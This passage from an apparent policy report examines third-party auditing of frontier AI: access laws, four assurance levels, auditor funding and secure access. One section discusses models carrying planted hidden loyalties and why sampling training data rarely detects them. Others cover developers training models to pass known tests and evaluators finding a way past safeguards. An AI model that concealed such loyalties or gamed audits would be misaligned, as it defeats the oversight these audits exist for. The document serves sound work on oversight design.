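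A badly drafted requirement can achieve very little. The Center cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had students check 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit. The law gives employers a lot of discretion to decide whether it covers their tools, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other 373 had broken it. A law on AI models could fail in the same way if it let developers decide which of their models were risky enough to audit.

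### Platform data and personal assistants

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act leaves the company less discretion than any of the American measures. A researcher applies to a national regulator, who checks that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses her funding and can keep the data secure. If she qualifies, the regulator requires the company to give her access, and she has to publish her results free of charge. The company can object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but it then has to propose an alternative. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

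Research under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or minors. The article also covers only online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. Under the Act, a platform spreads its users' content to the public. An assistant that reads one person's email and books her dinners doesn't do that, so Article 40 usually won't apply to it.

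There are some exceptions. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine, and an assistant built into a designated social network may contribute to risks that the network has to assess. But the article only gives researchers access to data. A version for assistants would also have to let researchers demand a test mode that switches their memory on and off.

### Four levels of assurance

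Even a good right of access doesn't establish how much an auditor's approval is worth. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits, but they are blunt about what an audit can't detect.

| Level | Typical duration | Access | Confidence it supports |
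|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Questions to several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; its reasoning; a few internal documents | No glaring problem in that system, largely on the company's word |
| 2: moderate | Several months or more | Some model internals; samples of training data and logs; decision records; staff interviews | Would expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but probably not deliberate deception |
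| 3: high | Several years | All models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Would expose most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Should hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 audits as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which could mean, for example, companies whose systems came within three months of the state of the art at some point in the previous year. They estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and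 level 4 infeasible, though they thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

The levels cover the whole company, because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the risk. A developer may have a well-behaved public model and a riskier one that only its staff use. It may also change a model's tools, memory or filters after the audit. At level 2, auditors therefore check that the public is using the model they tested.

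Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company withholds something without adequate justification, as financial auditors do when a client won't show them its books. That would deal with withheld evidence better than asking for more openness, because an unjustified redaction would then count against the company.

### Testing a claim that a model has no hidden loyalty

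Suppose a developer claims that its new model isn't secretly loyal to anyone, and asks auditors to confirm this.

At level 1, auditors can question several versions of the model and read its reasoning. In the experiments with planted loyalties, questioning revealed nothing until the auditor knew the principal's name, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the model has no such loyalty. The auditors could honestly report only that three weeks of tests found no sign of loyalty to, say, 25 named people.

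Level 2 gives auditors samples of the training data. If somebody planted ten conversations among a million, a random sample of 10,000 would have less than a 10% chance of including any of them, and a sample of 100,000 would have a 65% chance. If the company picks the sample, the chance may be zero. Auditors would also have to recognise a planted conversation when they saw it. Auditors at this level also assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, an assumption that would be false if its leaders had ordered the loyalty.

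At level 3, auditors can search all the training data and use records of computing power to look for undisclosed training runs. However, they count only runs above a size agreed in advance, and adding a narrow loyalty to a finished model might take only a smaller run. Level 4 is meant to catch small hidden runs as well, but nobody can carry out such an audit yet.

No audit can currently establish that a model has no hidden loyalty if the company is determined to hide one. Even perfect records might not reveal a loyalty that nobody planted. The recommended baseline is much better suited to other questions, such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack. A law that adopts the access levels should require auditors to state which of a company's claims their level of access can support. Otherwise, readers may assume that "passed at level 1" covers all of them.

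### Whether methods and auditors are ready

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supports outside assessment "where appropriate". Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outsiders can confirm a developer's tests, try different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. It treats their work as a complement to internal assessment, not a replacement, because internal teams know their systems best. Under this approach, developers use outside assessors at the times and depths the developers expect to be most informative.

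This is a sensible way to make the most of scarce experts, but it leaves the developer with the choices that a requirement is supposed to remove. The developer is also a poor judge of when an examination would reveal a fault it hasn't thought of.

The Forum argues more convincingly that the field lacks technical standards, so assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. The Center for Democracy and Technology agrees that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. If a law requires an audit anyway, the result may be a certificate that reassures people but gives them little information.

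Auditors can already make some useful checks without waiting for better science. They can repeat a developer's test to see whether they get the same result, and confirm that staff followed the company's release rules or that the public model is the one the company tested. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that repeating a test often reveals subtle but important problems, such as errors in how the developer ran it. Immature methods are a good reason to be modest about what an audit proves, but a weaker reason to leave a company's own tests unchecked, since the company's testers rely on the same methods.

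The shortage of auditors is harder to overcome. If ten developers each released four major models a year, level 1 audits of all 40 would cost $12 million to $24 million by Brundage and colleagues' estimates. That is very little for an industry in which, as Basu reports, OpenAI alone was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. If each audit took four people two months, the work would require about 27 full-time auditors. But if each level 2 audit took eight people six months, the same 40 models would require 160, more than four times METR's staff. These staffing figures are guesses, but they suggest that a law could require level 1 audits quite soon and should phase in level 2, starting with the few most advanced developers. Brundage and colleagues also propose accrediting auditors and letting a lead auditor hire specialists, so that no single organisation needs all the expertise.

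### Protecting what auditors see

Deeper audits expose more valuable secrets. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines this problem for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported the work, which drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. According to the paper, developers restrict access because they fear leaks, and evaluators then lack the information they need.

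Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of risk from giving evaluators access to a model. An intruder or a dishonest evaluator might steal the model, work out how to reproduce its abilities, tamper with it, or find a way past its safeguards. Somebody might also expose secrets by accident, lose a password or access key, or keep access after the work has ended. The risks depend on what the evaluator can reach, so Hurel and colleagues rate them separately for six types of access, from querying the model to entering the computers that run it.

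This allows precautions to match the evaluator's job. An evaluator who only sends questions needs a secure account that expires on time, while one who examines the model's internals might have to work in a locked room on the company's machines. Hurel and colleagues assign each precaution to the developer, the evaluator or both, which would help after a leak, when each may blame the other. They don't cover access by government regulators, so the Commission would need its own rules.

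Brundage and colleagues want secure testing environments that stop auditors from taking secrets away and stop the company from watching the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software of this kind, but only on small systems that weren't in public use. Until it works on full-sized models, a developer has a fair argument for making auditors come to its premises. The argument for keeping them out entirely is much weaker, because companies already let financial auditors and potential buyers see sensitive information under strict conditions.

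### Training to the audit

A law that lists specific tests invites the same problem as a lab's reused scenarios, because developers will train their models to pass them.

The obvious remedy is for the law to set the question an audit must answer and the auditor's rights, and to let the auditor choose the tests. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own measures and change the scope of an audit as problems emerge. They also want conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, for example when the company gives the model a new tool. If a product changes every few weeks, a certificate that stays valid for two years regardless would be a poor guide to it.

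Developers can reasonably reply that they need to know what the law expects, and that results are hard to compare when the test changes each time. Auditors could meet most of this objection by running a small published set of tests on every model, along with a larger secret set that they replace regularly. If a model did well on the published tests and badly on the secret ones, that difference would itself be a finding.

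### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to keep the company happy. Without falsifying anything, she might test for one week less or describe a worrying result as inconclusive.

Brundage and colleagues propose stronger safeguards at each level. Level 1 auditors would disclose conflicts of interest. At level 2, they would also need income from several sources and would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. They also suggest a non-profit body to supervise auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

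There is good evidence from another industry that how auditors are paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

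The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that changing payment alone would have been enough. It also relied on repeat measurements to expose false reports, and smoke is much easier to measure than a model's safety. But a regulator could copy the first two changes fairly cheaply. Developers would pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and the regulator would assign each one an accredited auditor at random. Repeating the measurements would cost more, because a second team would need the same access as the first. Doing this for one audit in ten might be enough, as long as no auditor knew in advance which one.
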